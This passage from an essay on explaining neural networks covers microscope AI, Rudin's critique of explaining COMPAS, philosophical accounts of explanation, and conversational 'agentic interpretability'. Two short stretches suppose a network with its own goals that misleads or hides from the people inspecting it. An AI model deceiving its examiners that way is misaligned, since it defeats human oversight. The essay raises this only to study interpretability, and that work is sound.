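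The hotel reviews show how this can go wrong. Chen and colleagues first use "Chicago" as an example of a word that people would intuitively think irrelevant and would therefore suspect was an error if the model relied on it. A few paragraphs later, they explain why the word is a good clue. A reader who followed the first intuition would reject some of the model's best answers. An explanation might also expand people's intuitions if it leads them to work out that invented reviews lack detail.

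### Studying a network instead of using it

The most ambitious version of the step from analysis to teaching is *microscope AI*, a proposal to train a network and then study what it has learned instead of letting it act. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, presents it as one of several ways in which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah hoped such work would make AI safer. Olah, commenting on the essay, credits Nick Cammarata with the name. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the idea to two steps:

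1. Train a network to predict some data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it does nothing except predict.
2. Use the tools to find out what the network learned about the data, and let that knowledge guide human decisions.

Olah compares a neural network to a telescope. Someone who looks through a telescope learns a little about the telescope and a great deal about the stars. Räz makes the same distinction between understanding *of* a model and understanding *with* a model. Understanding with a model means using the network to explain the data or the part of the world the data came from.

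This can work only if the network is not pursuing goals of its own, since a network that is might mislead the people examining it. *An overview of 11 proposals* questions whether one can always separate prediction from the search for good actions. A network that can answer "What is the best thing for this person to do?" probably has to run such a search. Even if the distinction is sound, the tools have to detect the search before the network can hide it.

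Extracting the knowledge must also take a reasonable amount of effort. Analyzing the modular addition network took a great deal of manual work, even though it had learned something people already knew. Olah hopes that people can understand the concepts in a program such as AlphaGo but expects the most useful ones to take more and more effort.

Human understanding then has to be enough for the purpose. It isn't enough to control a robot's hand, and relying on it is too slow and expensive for thousands of small decisions. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes this approach as more promising where people make a few important decisions, such as when running a company or planning research.

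Chen's theorems suggest that an examiner also needs to know where g departs from f, which even a perfect reading of g doesn't reveal. When a network uses the hospital's name on a cancer scan, doctors can discard that part of what it learned because they know that hospital names are not symptoms. But if the network uses a pattern that nobody recognizes, they need a new clinical study to find out whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Microscope AI can therefore suggest what to test or prove, and it is probably most useful where testing is easy.

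Early experience was discouraging. In a review posted under evhub's essay about a year later, Daniel Filan pointed out that strong go programs had changed how people play, and that players had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside the programs. Nobody even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of go that people have fully worked out.

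The AlphaZero study is the best evidence since then that studying the inside of a network can help people learn from it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites it as a sign that interpretability can pass knowledge to people from machines that exceed human experts. But the analysis only helped to choose the positions, and the grandmasters then learned from moves, much as Filan's go players had. Finding better examples may be a more realistic aim than producing a readable statement of what the network knows.

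### From a good lesson back to the network

Conversely, a rule that people learn can give the same answers as the network even if the network doesn't use that rule, because any two accurate methods have to agree most of the time. If a network is right in 98% of cases and a rule in 97%, they are both right, and so agree, in at least 95%, even if they have nothing else in common.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which the mistake has consequences. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. A second model that used race could therefore imitate the first one's predictions fairly well, but its explanation that someone is likely to be arrested "because they are black" would be false of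 the first model.

Rudin thinks that something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't conclude that COMPAS is fair, and adds that bias would be easier to detect and debate in a model people can read.

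Another reason to expect a lesson to differ from the network's method is that a good teacher picks a method that is short, uses familiar ideas and fits in a pupil's memory. Training doesn't select for these qualities, so a teachable rule, such as carrying digits in addition, is at most a hypothesis about how the network works.

One can avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer found the rules, but anyone can apply them by hand. They come close to serving all three purposes. They are a faithful explanation because they are the whole model, and a person can learn them in a minute. They also help a judge decide how much weight to give the prediction. COMPAS leaves out how serious the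 current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules leave it out too, but judges reading them would see the omission and could allow for it.

This is the most favorable case for using a single kind of explanation, but even here one explanation doesn't fully serve every purpose. The rules fully describe g, but a judge needs other knowledge to tell for which defendants the rules give wrong predictions. A student who has memorized the rules can predict as well as the model without knowing why people reoffend, just as a student could follow the tetracycline rule without knowing how the drug affects teeth.

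There also isn't always a simple model that performs as well as a complex one. Räz agrees with Rudin that people should prefer readable models when they perform about as well, and cites evidence that they often do for data in tables. When a simple model performs worse, Räz argues, it loses a different kind of truth because it captures less of the world. For example, the rules of a three-rule chess program would describe exactly how it plays, but they would be no use for teaching grandmasters.

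### How much an explanation may get wrong

Rudin would judge every explanation of a model by how faithful it is to the model. If an approximation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin also argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.

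That last step doesn't follow, because an account can leave out detail without misstating anything. The account of the addition network omits nearly everything about the individual weights, yet it correctly predicts what happens when one deletes a frequency. But Rudin is right to advise that texts that only describe how a model's outputs vary with its inputs be called something like "summaries of predictions", so that nobody mistakes them for descriptions of the computation.

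Rudin applies the standard to accounts of how a model works and explicitly excludes accounts of how the world works. The standard therefore applies to a chess lesson only if the teacher also claims to be describing how the computer plays.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the person who wants to understand, and holds that understanding can rest on things that are not strictly true. A subway map shows the wrong distances and tunnel locations, which helps passengers find their way, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez calls such a representation "true enough", a phrase taken from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

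Páez requires much more of an explanation than that users find it convincing. A simplified model of a network should be as faithful to the network as possible and understandable to its intended users, with its limits fully disclosed. Páez also rejects explanations that relate inputs to outputs and ignore the mechanism, because patterns that held in past data may not hold in future data. An exception is low-stakes advice such as film recommendations, where users may reasonably not care how the system works.

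The map also shows why a falsehood that is acceptable for one of the three purposes may not be acceptable for another. The map is "true enough," in Elgin's phrase, for changing trains but a poor guide for deciding whether to walk. Likewise, a simplification can be harmless in a lesson but ruinous for an engineer who is about to modify the network.

Páez prefers to speak of understanding partly because explanation in the traditional sense, which has to be true, seems impossible for opaque networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree, arguing in *What is Interpretability?* that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, apply to networks as they would to anything else in science. A more complicated explanation can be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They think people want *interpretation*, which turns one explanation into another that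 is easier to understand.

The addition network supports them against the claim of impossibility, at least for small networks. Their account is also attractive because it derives easier versions for different audiences from one true explanation. This works well for engineers, auditors and curious users, who all want to know about the same network at different levels of detail. It doesn't work for the student, because an explanation of g is still about g however much it is simplified.

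Räz defends pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of explanation and no single theory covers them all. But Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. Explanations must have a basis in fact and be understandable, and these requirements are in tension. Räz warns most strongly against simplifications that are merely easy to grasp, and suggests giving laypeople a sketch and access to an expert who can tell them where it departs from the full explanation.

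Pluralism fits the evidence best, because the tests give different results for the same text. Its weakness is that a developer whose account of a network fails the experiments can always say it was meant for another purpose. That excuse is acceptable only if the account passes the test for that purpose.

### Explanation as a conversation

A system that talks might give each person the kind of explanation they need. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should actively help people understand them over many exchanges. The model would keep track of what the user knows and finds confusing, as a good tutor does. A language model can respond to ideas in the student's own words, whereas GUIDON could represent a student only as a subset of its own rules.

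In one of their imagined examples, a chess system based on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It introduces a new concept under an invented name and sets puzzles at the edge of the player's ability. It also answers the player's questions, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could not ask questions about them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behavior, especially in a model that is trying to deceive, because it covers only what the two sides happen to raise. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the network directly. Their own approach relies on a cooperative model, and even cooperative models, they write, "do not know why they behave as they do". They compare such models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to teach the rules.

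*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an explanation of this kind depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it difficult for other researchers to reproduce it or isolate causes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for people to share and criticize. A summary makes the result easier to discuss, but it is another self-explanation, and readers would need experiments on the network to know whether it is true. Kim and colleagues also imagine combining self-explanation with such experiments. Researchers would alter a model's activations while it explains what has changed, and compare its explanation with the effects of the intervention.

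To test whether a person has learned a concept from the model, Kim and colleagues propose showing them new examples and asking whether the concept applies, counting the model's classification as correct. This again tests simulatability, so it measures knowledge of g. Where nobody can query the concept directly, they would measure results, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. The second test is worth running even when the first is available. A player might learn to recognize every position to which the model applies its new concept and still win no more games, either because the model gives the concept too much weight or because the player can't use it in a game.
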